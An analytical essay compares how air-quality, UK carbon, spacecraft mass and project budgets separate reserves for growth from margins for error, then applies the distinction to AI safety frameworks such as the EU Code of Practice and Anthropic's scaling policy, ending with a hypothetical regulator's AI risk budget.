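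DNR requires an applicant to prove that it needs the load, but its published procedure does not include checking whether the budget omits similar sources or whether the margin is still large enough. A state could require that check for omissions above a certain size and still let a small factory get its permit without a full revision of the budget.

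## How air, carbon, spacecraft and project budgets treat spare room

Air-quality planners and the British government also have to decide what to do with spare room under a cap. Spacecraft engineers keep mass in reserve, and project managers keep money. All of them must allow for both additions and mistakes, but the terms they use are confusingly similar. In US air planning, a "safety margin" is room that a state may give to road traffic, while in spacecraft design a "growth allowance" mainly covers estimates that turn out too low.

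### A safety margin that traffic can use

The federal government limits the concentration of ozone and several other pollutants in outdoor air. If an area used to break one of these limits and now meets it, the state writes a maintenance plan to show that the air will stay clean enough. The plan forecasts emissions from all sources and assigns part of the total, the motor vehicle emissions budget, to road traffic. Before regional planners approve a programme of new highways, they must show that emissions from the resulting traffic fit within this budget, a check called transport conformity.

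The definitions are in section 93.101 of the federal rules, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Determining Conformity of Federal Actions to State or Federal Implementation Plans*. In outline:

safety margin = total emissions that would meet the requirement − projected emissions from all sources

Suppose a city could emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a day and still meet the ozone limit. Its maintenance plan projects 85 tons a day, including 30 from road traffic, so the safety margin is 15 tons. If the state assigns 6 of those tons to traffic, the road budget rises to 36 tons and the remaining margin is 9 tons.

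Under section 93.124, planners may not use the 15 tons unless the plan states both how much vehicle emissions could rise without breaking the requirement and that some or all of that amount is available to them. Otherwise, the road budget stays at the plan's forecast of 30 tons, even if the plan forecasts that the area will meet the limit early. Planners also may not take room from factories or other sources unless the plan sets up a way to do so.

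North Carolina followed this route in a revision submitted in December 2022. EPA's *Air Plan Approval; North Carolina; Revision to Approved Motor Vehicle Emissions Budgets* (2024) approved new 2026 forecasts for road vehicles and nonroad engines, and new safety margins. The state had recalculated the forecasts with MOVES3, at the time EPA's latest approved model of vehicle emissions. It then allocated part of what EPA called the "newly available safety margin".

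A new model changes only the estimate of vehicle emissions. A better estimate is a legitimate reason to release spare room, as it would be for a river's margin of safety. But the next model may raise the estimate again, possibly after the new roads have opened.

#### Whether the gap was ever meant for errors

The air planners' safety margin is, in substance, a growth reserve. Neither its definition nor the rule on using it mentions uncertainty. The margin is the difference between two estimates, and a state may assign all of it to traffic. If the invented city did that and traffic grew to fill its budget, projected emissions would be exactly 100 tons a day, so any underestimate would put the city over the limit. Any unused part of the margin protects against errors, as an unused growth reserve on a river does.

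The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set its health-based limits on pollutant concentrations with "an adequate margin of safety". Highway planners cannot use that margin, which was designed to cover uncertainty about how pollution affects health rather than errors in traffic forecasts.

The conformity rules rely mostly on checking forecasts and repeating them. In larger cities with serious ozone or carbon monoxide problems, planners must test their travel models against traffic counts no more than ten years old. Everywhere the rules apply, planners must repeat the regional emissions analysis at least every four years. If they miss the deadline, they have 12 months before their approval lapses. By contrast, few of the nutrient budgets in the Mississippi review had a date or trigger for reassessment.

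Planners also cannot count reductions from a delayed pollution-control measure until someone has given assurance that it will happen. A similar rule would have protected the example river when the expected cuts in farm pollution never came.

Some areas have so much spare room that they hardly need to divide it up. A state can use a simpler "limited maintenance plan" where air pollution is far below the limit and no plausible growth in vehicle emissions would cause a violation. Few of the rivers in earlier sections have that much spare room.

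### Britain's leftover carbon

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 sets five-year caps on greenhouse gas emissions, called carbon budgets. The government measures emissions in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (Mt), which counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. To reward early cuts, section 17 of the Act lets ministers add some or all of any unused budget to the next one. They must first consult the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, but need not follow its advice.

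A river's growth reserve is a forecast of what new sources will need, while a carbon surplus is calculated after the period ends, once emissions have been counted. The surplus can still come from luck or a change in the accounts, so it may not be as safe to spend as it seems.

#### The 88 million tonnes held for inventory changes

The second carbon budget, for 2013 to 2017, ended with a surplus of 384 Mt. In *Carry-forward of surplus emissions* (February 2019), the Committee's chairman, Deben, advised the government not to carry any of it forward. He attributed the surplus very largely to accounting changes in the EU's emissions trading system and the lasting effects of the recession. He argued that the government should meet its budgets by cutting emissions rather than relying on statistical revisions, which can go up or down.

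In June the energy minister, Chris Skidmore, kept 88 Mt of the 384 Mt surplus. He told Parliament that it would serve "solely as a contingency" against changes in the baseline and that the government would release it once it was clearly not needed (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*). In a written answer, *Carbon Budgets*, Skidmore (2019) called the decision a technical one. Utility Week's *Government faces criticism carbon budget surplus move* reported that the chancellor, Philip Hammond, had prompted the decision.

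The Climate Change Committee explained in its *Response to decision on carry-forward of surplus emissions from second carbon budget* (2019) that the expected revisions concerned peatland and global warming potentials, the factors that convert other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent. Damaged peat bogs had been releasing greenhouse gases for years, but the official inventory had not fully included them. Once it did, it showed UK land use and forestry as a net emitter of greenhouse gases in every year since 1990, rather than a net absorber.

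The 88 Mt, about 3.5% of the third budget's cap, was therefore a margin for error that ministers created out of spare room. They stated its cause and set a condition for giving it up. Few of the water budgets in earlier sections include such a clear explanation of their margins.

The contingency had weak legal protection, however. The decision raised the whole cap for 2018 to 2022 from 2,544 to 2,632 Mt, according to the UK government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* (2024), and the new cap did not separate the extra 88 Mt from the rest. If emissions had run high because people drove more, ministers could have used the contingency to stay within the law, breaking only their promise to Parliament and the Committee.

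The government kept the promise. It counted 2,153 Mt for the period and compared this with the original cap, which left a surplus of 391 Mt. Against the raised cap, the surplus would have been 479 Mt. This outcome is weak evidence of whether 88 Mt was the right size, because inventory changes four times as large would also have fitted within the original cap. The final statement does not give how many tonnes the revisions added.

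Accounts differ on whether the government took the Committee's advice in 2019. The Committee noted that ministers had accepted its main point, that the surplus should not weaken future commitments. In *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses 'surplus'*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Gabbatiss (2024) described the decision as the first time the government had ignored the Committee's advice on the subject. Both descriptions are fair, because the government carried surplus tonnes forward against advice, but not to allow more pollution.

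Since revisions go both ways, as Deben points out, a better method may be to adjust the cap in both directions. If a revised inventory adds 50 Mt of peatland emissions that were always there, ministers could restate the cap on the new basis and explain why. They could lower it in the same way when a revision reduces the count. A contingency that only raises the cap lets the government keep the gains from favourable revisions while avoiding the losses from unfavourable ones.

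#### Why the Committee opposed carrying over 391 million tonnes

When the third budget ended, the government asked whether it should carry the new surplus forward. Forster, then the Committee's interim chair, gave "unequivocal" advice against it in a February 2024 letter, *Advice on the Third Carbon Budget carry-over*. Carrying over the full amount would have raised the fourth budget from 1,950 to 2,341 Mt. The country could then have met a target meant to reduce emissions while emitting about 9% more than in the previous five years.

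The Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024) attributes most of the surplus to outside events, notably the pandemic and an EU decision on its trading cap. Gabbatiss reported that the tighter cap accounted for roughly half.

The official accounts show how an EU decision could create room in a British carbon budget. Until the end of 2020, the UK took part in the EU's emissions trading system. For power stations and factories in that system, the carbon budget counted the UK's notional share of the EU cap instead of their actual emissions. Between 2018 and 2019, that share fell from 152 to 104 Mt. The total that counted towards the carbon budget fell by 53 Mt, while the UK's net emissions fell by only about 14 Mt.

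The Committee had another objection, which would apply even to a surplus from real cuts. It had recommended each budget's level on the understanding that nothing would carry over. Parliament also set the fourth budget when the target for 2050 was an 80% cut. It has since raised that target to 100%, so meeting the old cap exactly would leave the country behind schedule.

In May 2024 the UK government decided not to carry any of the surplus forward. *UK overachieves another carbon emissions target and rejects rollover* described the result as "no additional headroom" for emissions in the coming years. This is still the latest decision, because the fourth budget runs until the end of 2027 and has no final surplus yet.

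#### The next surpluses

The UK government's *Carbon budget and growth delivery plan* (2025) still lists surpluses carried forward from earlier budgets among the permitted "flexibilities". The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) adjusted that plan for the latest inventory and compared it with the legal caps.

| Carbon budget | Cap (Mt) | Counted or projected (Mt) | Room left (Mt) |
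| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third, 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 2,153 counted | 391 |
| Fourth, 2023–2027 | 1,950 | 1,788 projected | 162 |
| Fifth, 2028–2032 | 1,725 | 1,404 projected | 321 |
| Sixth, 2033–2037 | 965 | 963 projected | 2 |

Refusing the surplus in 2024 was easy for ministers because they already expected emissions to stay below the fourth budget without it. Refusing will be harder for the sixth budget, where the projected room is only 0.2% of the cap. The projected surplus from the fifth budget would raise that cap by a third, so a government about to miss the sixth would have a strong reason to use the surplus.

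With so little room, errors in the inventory also matter more. The same inventory adjustments lowered the 1990 figure from which the UK measures its cuts, and so turned its international pledge for 2035 from narrowly met to narrowly missed. A contingency like the one in 2019 would be easier to justify for the sixth budget than it was for the third, provided ministers sized it to a particular expected revision.

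The plan includes some caution, but not as a separate margin. Where officials thought a policy might deliver less than intended and could not prevent the shortfall, they lowered its expected savings. This resembles a TMDL whose margin consists of cautious assumptions. The Climate Change Committee also wants the government to prepare explicit contingency measures, such as a faster switch to electric cars and heat pumps. These measures have an advantage over a reserve of spare tonnes, because nobody can use the measures to justify more emissions.

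### Kilograms on a spacecraft

A rocket can lift only so much, and spacecraft almost always get heavier between the first drawings and the launch pad. Brackets need thickening, and cables turn out longer than expected. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics deals with this in its standard S-120, *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems*, which separates two amounts:

predicted mass = basic mass + mass growth allowance

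mass margin = allowable mass − predicted mass

The basic mass is the current estimate, based on the latest design. The mass growth allowance is the increase engineers expect as the same design matures. They set it part by part, with a large percentage for a rough sketch, a smaller one for a finished drawing and nothing for a part they have weighed. The mass margin is the difference between the mass limit and the sum of the basic mass and the allowance.

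The growth allowance covers estimates that are too low for parts already in the design, so despite its name it has little in common with a river's growth reserve. If the project adds a camera, the camera's mass and its own growth allowance both come out of the mass margin.

Suppose a spacecraft may weigh up to 1,000 kg. Its basic mass is 800 kg and its growth allowance is 100 kg, so its margin is 100 kg. The design includes an antenna with a basic mass of 10 kg and an allowance of 2 kg.

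| Event | Basic mass | Growth allowance | Mass margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Finished antenna weighs 11 kg | 801 | 98 | 101 |
| Finished antenna weighs 14 kg instead | 804 | 98 | 98 |
| Project adds a 20 kg camera with a 5 kg allowance | 820 | 105 | 75 |

Once the engineers weigh the antenna, they know its mass and remove its allowance, whatever the result. If it weighs 11 kg, the margin grows by 1 kg. If it weighs 14 kg, the margin shrinks by 2 kg. The allowance therefore shrinks only when the engineers learn more about the mass, and a river's margin of safety should likewise shrink only when knowledge improves.

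The separation is only partial, because the mass margin has to cover both added equipment and any growth beyond the allowance. If a project uses most of its margin for cameras, it has little left for an antenna that turns out to have twice its predicted mass. But the project can see the expected growth on a separate line, and it cannot treat those kilograms as available.

### Money held back on large projects

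Organisations disagree about which project reserves to call contingency and which to call management reserve. The Project Management Institute, a professional body, uses contingency for identified risks and management reserve for unforeseen work. It includes contingency, but not management reserve, in the cost baseline, the approved plan against which managers measure spending.

The US Department of Energy divides the spare money in its large construction projects by who controls it. The contractor controls a management reserve for unforeseen work within its contract. The department's project director controls the contingency, which can pay for changes outside the contract. A contractor whose estimates were poor has to use its own reserve first and ask the department for anything more. The department pays for a change of plan without using up the reserve that covers the contractor's mistakes.

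A reserve can also hide mistakes. Suppose a task budgeted at $10 million costs $13 million, and the project holds a $5 million reserve. An honest report shows a $3 million overrun and an untouched reserve, although the project will need some of that reserve to pay the bill. If the manager instead moves $3 million from the reserve into the finished task's budget, the report shows a $2 million reserve and no overrun, even though the project has spent the same amount and the task cost 30% more than its original budget.

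Cost-control rules on US government contracts forbid managers to use management reserve to erase overruns that have already happened. Managers may assign it to future work if they record the amount and the reason. Erasing an overrun would hide a poor estimate, and the same team's other estimates may be just as poor. A state would make a similar mistake if it charged leaking septic systems to its growth reserve without reviewing the rest of its inventory.

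Design and manufacturing problems used up the F-35 fighter program's management reserve faster than planned, and by 2007 the level was untenable, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2008). The Defense Department raised the reserve from about $400 million to about $1 billion by cutting test resources, including two test aircraft. GAO considered this risky because the tests were meant to find design problems before production increased.

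The project restored its reserve by giving up some of its means of finding errors. It looked better protected because it had more money for problems, but it was less likely to find them early. A state would make much the same trade if it closed river monitoring stations to pay for a larger margin of safety.

### What the better-separated budgets have in common

The table compares where each budget keeps its room for additions and its room for errors.

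| Budget | Room for additions | Room for errors | Who controls the room for errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US road emissions | Safety margin | No separate amount | Nobody |
| UK third carbon budget | Surplus, if ministers carry it forward | 88 Mt contingency | Ministers |
| Spacecraft | Mass margin | Mass growth allowance, then mass margin | Engineers, part by part |
| US energy projects | Department's contingency | Contractor's management reserve | Contractor |

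Spacecraft and energy projects best separate growth reserves from uncertainty margins, and they define each by the kind of event that uses it. They count an antenna that turns out heavier than expected differently from a new camera, even if each adds 5 kg. Labelling an amount is much less effective on its own. The British contingency had a clear purpose, but it was part of a single legal cap, and the ministers who controlled it would have gained from spending it.

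Spare room is better protected when whoever wants to use it has to ask someone else for it. In air planning, highway planners want the room, the state decides whether to offer it, and EPA approves the plan. A state water agency that both issues permits and controls the margin lacks this check unless EPA reviews the change.

All of these budgets except the spacecraft's also depend on written reasons. North Carolina had to state how much of its safety margin it was giving to traffic, and British ministers had to state what would end their contingency. These written reasons let outsiders notice later if the spare room was used for something else. Spacecraft engineers have a stronger check because they can weigh the finished part.

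### Where the comparison breaks down

The spacecraft method works in large part because engineers can weigh everything that will fly before launch. They also know the rocket's limit fairly well, and if the total is too high, they can leave an instrument behind. A river's capacity to absorb pollution, by contrast, is an estimate, and the state issues permits years before a drought tests it.

The consequences of exceeding a budget also differ. A legislature can grant more money to a project that runs out, but it can't increase the amount of pollution a river can absorb. Exceeding a carbon budget breaks the law, but the cap is one point on a long emissions path, and an extra 10 Mt does roughly the same harm just below it as just above it. The argument for pooling, which saves room by letting one reserve serve several needs, is therefore easier to accept for money and carbon than for a river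 where pollution above a certain level kills the fish.

A budget for the risk of catastrophe would be harder to run than any of these, because nobody could measure how much of it had been used. Britain, by contrast, knew its carbon surplus to within the errors of an inventory. If a regulator capped the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and the true chance was 3%, there would still be about an 86% chance of five years passing without one. The regulator might then take those years as proof of unused risk and carry it forward to allow more activity, even though the risk had been above the cap the whole time.

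## What AI safety frameworks and rules put in their buffers

By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Some of these companies, and the EU in its guidance to them, leave a gap between what a model can do in tests and the level at which the model would be too dangerous. The gap could allow for abilities the model gains later, which resembles a growth reserve, or for abilities the tests missed, which resembles a margin of safety.

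### A risk tolerance that developers can spend

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) comes close to proposing a pollution budget for AI, and borrows methods from aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked mainly at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk.

Under the proposal, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and severity of harm per year. It then translates the tolerance into two measurements, one of how dangerous a model's abilities are and one of how well the safeguards work. In a fictional example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must reach a level of security meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the tolerance, the ability threshold and the safeguard level determine the third.

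Campos and colleagues called the tolerance a risk "budget" that developers may "spend" up to its limit and divide among abilities. A company that wants to improve its model's coding might allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks.

AI safety frameworks and rules set aside none of their risk budget. For example, a company with a 1% risk tolerance might allocate 0.5 percentage points to cyberattacks, 0.3 to biological weapons and 0.2 to loss of control over the model. That would use up the whole budget from the first day, with no reserve for growth and no stated margin for uncertainty.

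The proposal by Campos and colleagues does include caution in its testing rules, rather than in its budget, and these rules address weak testing and later progress separately. To guard against weak testing, developers should design their tests to give an upper bound on a model's abilities, and should try as hard to bring out those abilities as an attacker would. This works like the cautious assumptions in many TMDLs. To account for later progress, developers should repeat the tests after a set increase in training compute, and also at fixed time intervals. The fixed intervals allow for post-training enhancements, meaning better prompts, added tools and other changes that make a finished model more capable.

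The AI equivalent of an uncounted source is a route to harm that the developer overlooked. Campos and colleagues gave the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer may have estimated the biological risk from what a model learned in training, then find that the model can add to that risk by using material a user gives it. If this adds 0.1 percentage points to the full budget above, the risk was already 1.1% before anyone noticed. The developer should revise its risk estimates and strengthen its safeguards, or pause development if it can't. Because few safeguards work against the most serious risks, Campos and colleagues expected developers to stay within the tolerance mostly by limiting what their models can do.

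#### Whose budget it is

Campos and colleagues defined the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. They thought regulators should ideally set it, but wanted each developer to set its own until regulators do. The combined risk could then be much higher than any one developer's tolerance. If five developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9% a year.

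Their main example from another industry has the same gap. The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flight. At that rate, 10,000 aircraft flying around the clock would have one catastrophe about every 11 years, and 20,000 would have one about every six. A limit per flight hour needs no growth reserve because it lets the total rise with the number of flights. Under a cap on total risk, someone has to decide how much to keep for developers and models that don't exist yet.

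### Errors and borrowing inside one AI system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, used a risk budget for a different purpose. Their proposed monitoring system watches a single AI system in use and estimates how much of its risk comes from its data, its hardware and its models. They defined risk as expected harm and wrote:

total risk ≈ data risk + hardware risk + model risk

Each part has its own maximum, and the three maximums add up to the total budget. The first equation is only approximate, partly because the parts can interact in ways that the estimates miss. Banerjee and Raju therefore required any resulting excess, which they called decomposition error, to fit "within the available risk budget", but they did not reserve a separate part of the budget for it or specify its size.

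They also noted that a system can stay within its total budget while one part exceeds its maximum, if other parts leave enough of their budgets unused. A hypothetical system with a budget of 10 units shows how this can use up the room for error.

| | Maximum | Estimate if the model keeps to its limit | Estimate if the model borrows 1 unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hardware | 2 | 1 | 1 |
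| Model | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| True total if interactions add 2 | | 10 | 11 |

Both estimated totals are under 10, but the extra unit for the model uses room the system needed to cover the error. The unused shares of the data and hardware were an unplanned margin.

Banerjee and Raju proposed separate limits on each part, which would forbid the borrowing. But separate limits alone would not cover the error. If all three parts used their full shares, the estimated total would be 10 and the true total 12. To be safe, the designer would have to make the three limits add up to no more than 8.

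The paper also includes a confidence target. The probability that every part stays within its limit over a chosen period should be at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure that someone has to choose. Reckhow and others proposed a similar target for rivers. Both targets have the same weakness, because their guarantees depend on well-calibrated estimates of risks that nobody can observe directly.

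Banerjee and Raju also reserved no budget for growth, although they expected AI systems to change after release through software updates, new data and new hardware. They allowed for further components, such as external tools. Since the total is the sum of the components' maximums, adding a component would raise the total unless the designer reduced the other maximums.

### The EU's single safety margin

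The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

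A company that signs the Code must divide each main systemic risk into tiers, based at least on what a model can do, and explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 of the safety and security chapter requires the company to include a safety margin in that judgement. The margin must take account of "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

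- the sources of risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
- the assessment itself, for example tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do
- the safeguards, for example users finding ways around them

So one margin covers later improvements, errors in assessment, and safeguards that fail. In the terms used for rivers, it at least partly combines a growth reserve with an uncertainty margin.

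Suppose a company considers a model unacceptable if it can score 60% on a test of dangerous skills, and keeps a 10-point margin by stopping at 50%. Its new model scores 49%, so the company releases it. But the testers used poor prompts, and a skilled user could have got 55%. Six months later, an upgrade adds another 6 points, and the model can now reach 61%. The margin would have covered either 6-point increase alone, but together they add 12 points.

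#### What counts as a later improvement

Under the Code, a company judges one model at a time, and an entirely new model needs its own assessment before release. The margin for "capability improvements" is therefore mostly for changes to a model the company has already assessed, much as a spacecraft's mass growth allowance is for parts already in the design. This differs somewhat from a pollution reserve for new factories on a river.

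Even so, the phrase covers two kinds of event. If the company connects its model to new tools, it has decided to add risk, as a state does when it issues a permit. If users discover a better way to prompt the same model, the model hasn't changed, but the company has learned that its original test was too weak. The Code's wording doesn't separate these cases, and a company could reasonably put the second under either of the first two headings.

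Other parts of the Code deal with future models without using the margin. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and give its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also describe how it plans to develop a model over the next six months. If it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going further. These duties give the EU's AI Office something like a growth forecast, but the Code doesn't require companies to set aside any risk for that growth.

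#### How large the margin must be

The European Commission set no number for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". This gives companies at least as much freedom as the Clean Water Act gives states. In practice they have even more, because they may estimate risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A company can't subtract a margin from "moderate" the way a state can subtract 10 kg from 100 kg, so it would have to build the margin into its tests, for example by acting at a lower score.

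The company must give the AI Office details of its safety margins for each model, along with the foreseeable conditions in which its case for the model would no longer hold. The company could use this report to show how much of the margin is for weak tests and how much is for later upgrades. Measure 4.1 does not require this breakdown, and an official given only a combined figure could not tell whether a planned upgrade would use margin that the company needed for testing errors.

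METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a template (2025) for companies that want their frameworks to follow the Code. Its call for "appropriate safety margins" is worded just as openly.

### How Anthropic's buffer changed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its framework several times since 2023. The framework first relied on tests at intervals defined by time and by growth in computing power, and later on regular reports.

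| Version | When Anthropic checks | Room before a dangerous level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After every fourfold increase in computing power, and every three months | Tests for early warning signs; counts abilities that cheap extra work could add |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | At steps in computing power and at fixed times | Model must be "sufficiently far away" from the threshold |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk report every three to six months | No buffer stated in the main text |

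The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models into safety levels, each with stricter precautions than the last. Anthropic (2023) promised to look for warning signs before a model needed the next level's precautions, and to pause training before the model's abilities outstripped its security. In material for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic said it tested models "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". The policy required tests at every fourfold increase in computing power, and also every three months. Google DeepMind's early framework also spaced its tests by growth in computing power.

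Spacing tests in this way limits how much a model can improve between them, and looking for early signs leaves a margin for the improvement that can still happen. Neither measure helps much if the tests are weak, because a test that misses an ability will probably miss it again next time.

The 2023 policy also counted a model as dangerous if it already had certain abilities or could gain them through extra work costing less than 1% of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers had to consider what someone could add for under $1 million. This would catch abilities that a basic test had missed and cheap improvements that users might make later. But Anthropic limited the extra work to the best techniques it knew of at the time, so the rule made no allowance for techniques invented later.

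By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2) let the company release a model under its existing precautions if the model's abilities were far enough from the threshold. That distance could allow for further progress, weak tests or both. A reader can't tell how much was for each, as with a merged pool.

#### The 2026 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. Its main sections contain no testing interval based on computing power, no stated buffer and no numerical limit on risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that remains after its safeguards. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a powerful model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after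 deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks.

These reports could give outsiders a better picture of total risk than a test score and an unexplained margin. But they describe only the risk a company has found and include no reserve for the risk it has missed. The company still has to judge each time whether the evidence leaves enough room for error, and no published figure shows whether that room is shrinking.

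Anthropic wrote that, for AI that automates research, it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder precautions. This change could restore a buffer. A company that adopted such a threshold could state how much of the gap between it and the main threshold was for progress and how much was for measurement error.

### Few companies state how much risk they accept

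Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. None of the companies stated a risk tolerance that combined a probability with a severity. On the criteria about setting a tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%.

Several companies described the harm they want to avoid without saying what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. For misuse, xAI used a lower threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". These descriptions are like a TMDL that names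 the fish to be protected but omits the loading capacity.

Without a stated tolerance, an outsider cannot check whether a buffer is large enough. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had adequately shown that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk acceptable.

Their scores for testing separate the two purposes of a buffer better than most of the frameworks do.

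| What the framework should explain | Highest score | Low scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How tests match the efforts of real attackers | OpenAI, 90% | Five companies at 0% |
| How often the company repeats its tests | Anthropic, 100% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| How later enhancements affect the results | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |

The first row concerns errors in today's tests, and the other two concern progress after those tests. Anthropic was the only company to set its testing intervals by both time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, promised new tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Microsoft promised to test again at least every six months, partly to catch the effects of fine-tuning and new tools. Most companies made no firm commitment to regular tests, so any buffer they have must cover progress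 over an unknown period.

A low score partly measures how far a company's approach differs from SaferAI's, because Stelling and colleagues worked there and took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the evaluation. They assessed only what the frameworks promise, and a company may test more often than it says. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its 100% for test frequency doesn't apply to the 2026 version. The absence of a numerical tolerance is easier to verify than the percentages and depends much less on the reviewers' judgement.

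### No shared numerical budget

Neither these frameworks nor the EU Code contains a numerical risk budget shared among developers. The Code requires each company to judge its own models against criteria it wrote itself. Companies may use forecasts made jointly with others to estimate how soon more dangerous models will arrive, but they don't have to divide an allowed total of risk among themselves.

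*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively proposed that a company set the risk threshold for its second-highest level of precautions a hundred times lower than the threshold for its highest. If the upper threshold were a 0.01% yearly risk before safeguards, the lower one would be 0.0001%. The gap would give the company time to prepare and some protection against bad risk estimates, though IAPS did not specify how much of the gap was for each purpose. Because each company would use the thresholds to classify its own models, they would not limit the combined risk from several companies.

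Anthropic now gives this dependence on other companies as a reason for not promising to keep risk low by itself. It argues that total risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the world could become less safe. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes some further commitments only on the condition that competitors do the same. It thinks the best way to carry out the recommendations is probably to have outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. Oversight would then be shared, but Anthropic did not propose a total amount of risk for those bodies to divide.

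Some companies' rules work in the opposite direction from a shared budget. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider competitors' risks when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer's AI gained dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Under a shared cap, the other developer's model would use up part of the total and leave less for Anthropic. The 2026 policy still allows such comparisons, but Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the risk report if a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

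## Should an AI risk budget keep the two apart?

If a regulator ever caps the risk of an AI catastrophe, it should probably reserve separate amounts for growth and for errors, and enlarge the error margin every time it admits a new system. Nobody seems to have published an argument about this choice, so the case for it relies on AI risk research written for other purposes and on inference from rivers, where combining the two reserves let growth use up the margin for error.

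### What each amount would cover

In an AI risk budget, growth means risk that somebody decides to add through new developers, stronger models or new uses, such as letting a model operate a power grid. Uncertainty covers tests that underestimate a known danger, safeguards that work less well than expected, and hazards that nobody has identified.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives a plausible example of an uncounted source. Someone could steal an AI company's algorithms and use them to do harm, even if the company never built a dangerous model itself. A budget with one line for each released model would not include this risk.

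A state can measure what a sewage plant discharges, but has to estimate how much pollution the river can take. An AI regulator would know the ceiling on total risk exactly, because it would choose it, but would have to estimate how much risk each developer creates. If the evaluators use similar methods for every developer, they will probably make similar mistakes, and the total error will grow with the number of developers.

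### A ceiling of 100 units

In a hypothetical example, a regulator caps the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and divides it into 100 units, each a one-in-a-million chance. Probabilities this small can be added together. Five developers hold 15 units each, and the regulator keeps 15 for growth and 10 for uncertainty.

Suppose the true risk is 20% higher than every estimate. The five developers then create 90 units of risk instead of 75, which is still under the ceiling. If a sixth developer takes the whole growth reserve, the estimated risk rises to 90 units, but the true risk rises to 108. The true risk now exceeds the ceiling, even though the regulator followed its rules and allocated none of the margin.

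The margin was too small because it was a fixed amount, while the error grew with the allocations. To cover an error of a given percentage, the regulator needs:

largest total of allocations = ceiling ÷ (1 + error)

If the true risk is 20% above the estimates, allocations must stop at 100 ÷ 1.2, or 83.3 units. The margin is then 16.7 units, and the sixth developer can have only 8.3. If the true risk is three times the estimates, allocations must stop at about 33 units. The five existing developers would have to cut their risk from 15 units each to 6.7, leaving none for a sixth.

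| Allocations | Estimated risk | True risk if 20% higher | True risk if three times as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five developers at 15 | 75 | 90 | 225 |
| A sixth developer at 15 | 90 | 108 | 270 |
| A sixth developer at 8.3 | 83.3 | 100 | 250 |
| Five developers at 6.7 | 33.3 | 40 | 100 |
| Growth takes a merged pool of 25 | 100 | 120 | 300 |

#### What the ceiling promises

The two error figures can describe the same state of knowledge. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that its estimates are right and a 10% chance that they are three times too low. The expected risk is then 20% higher than estimated, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

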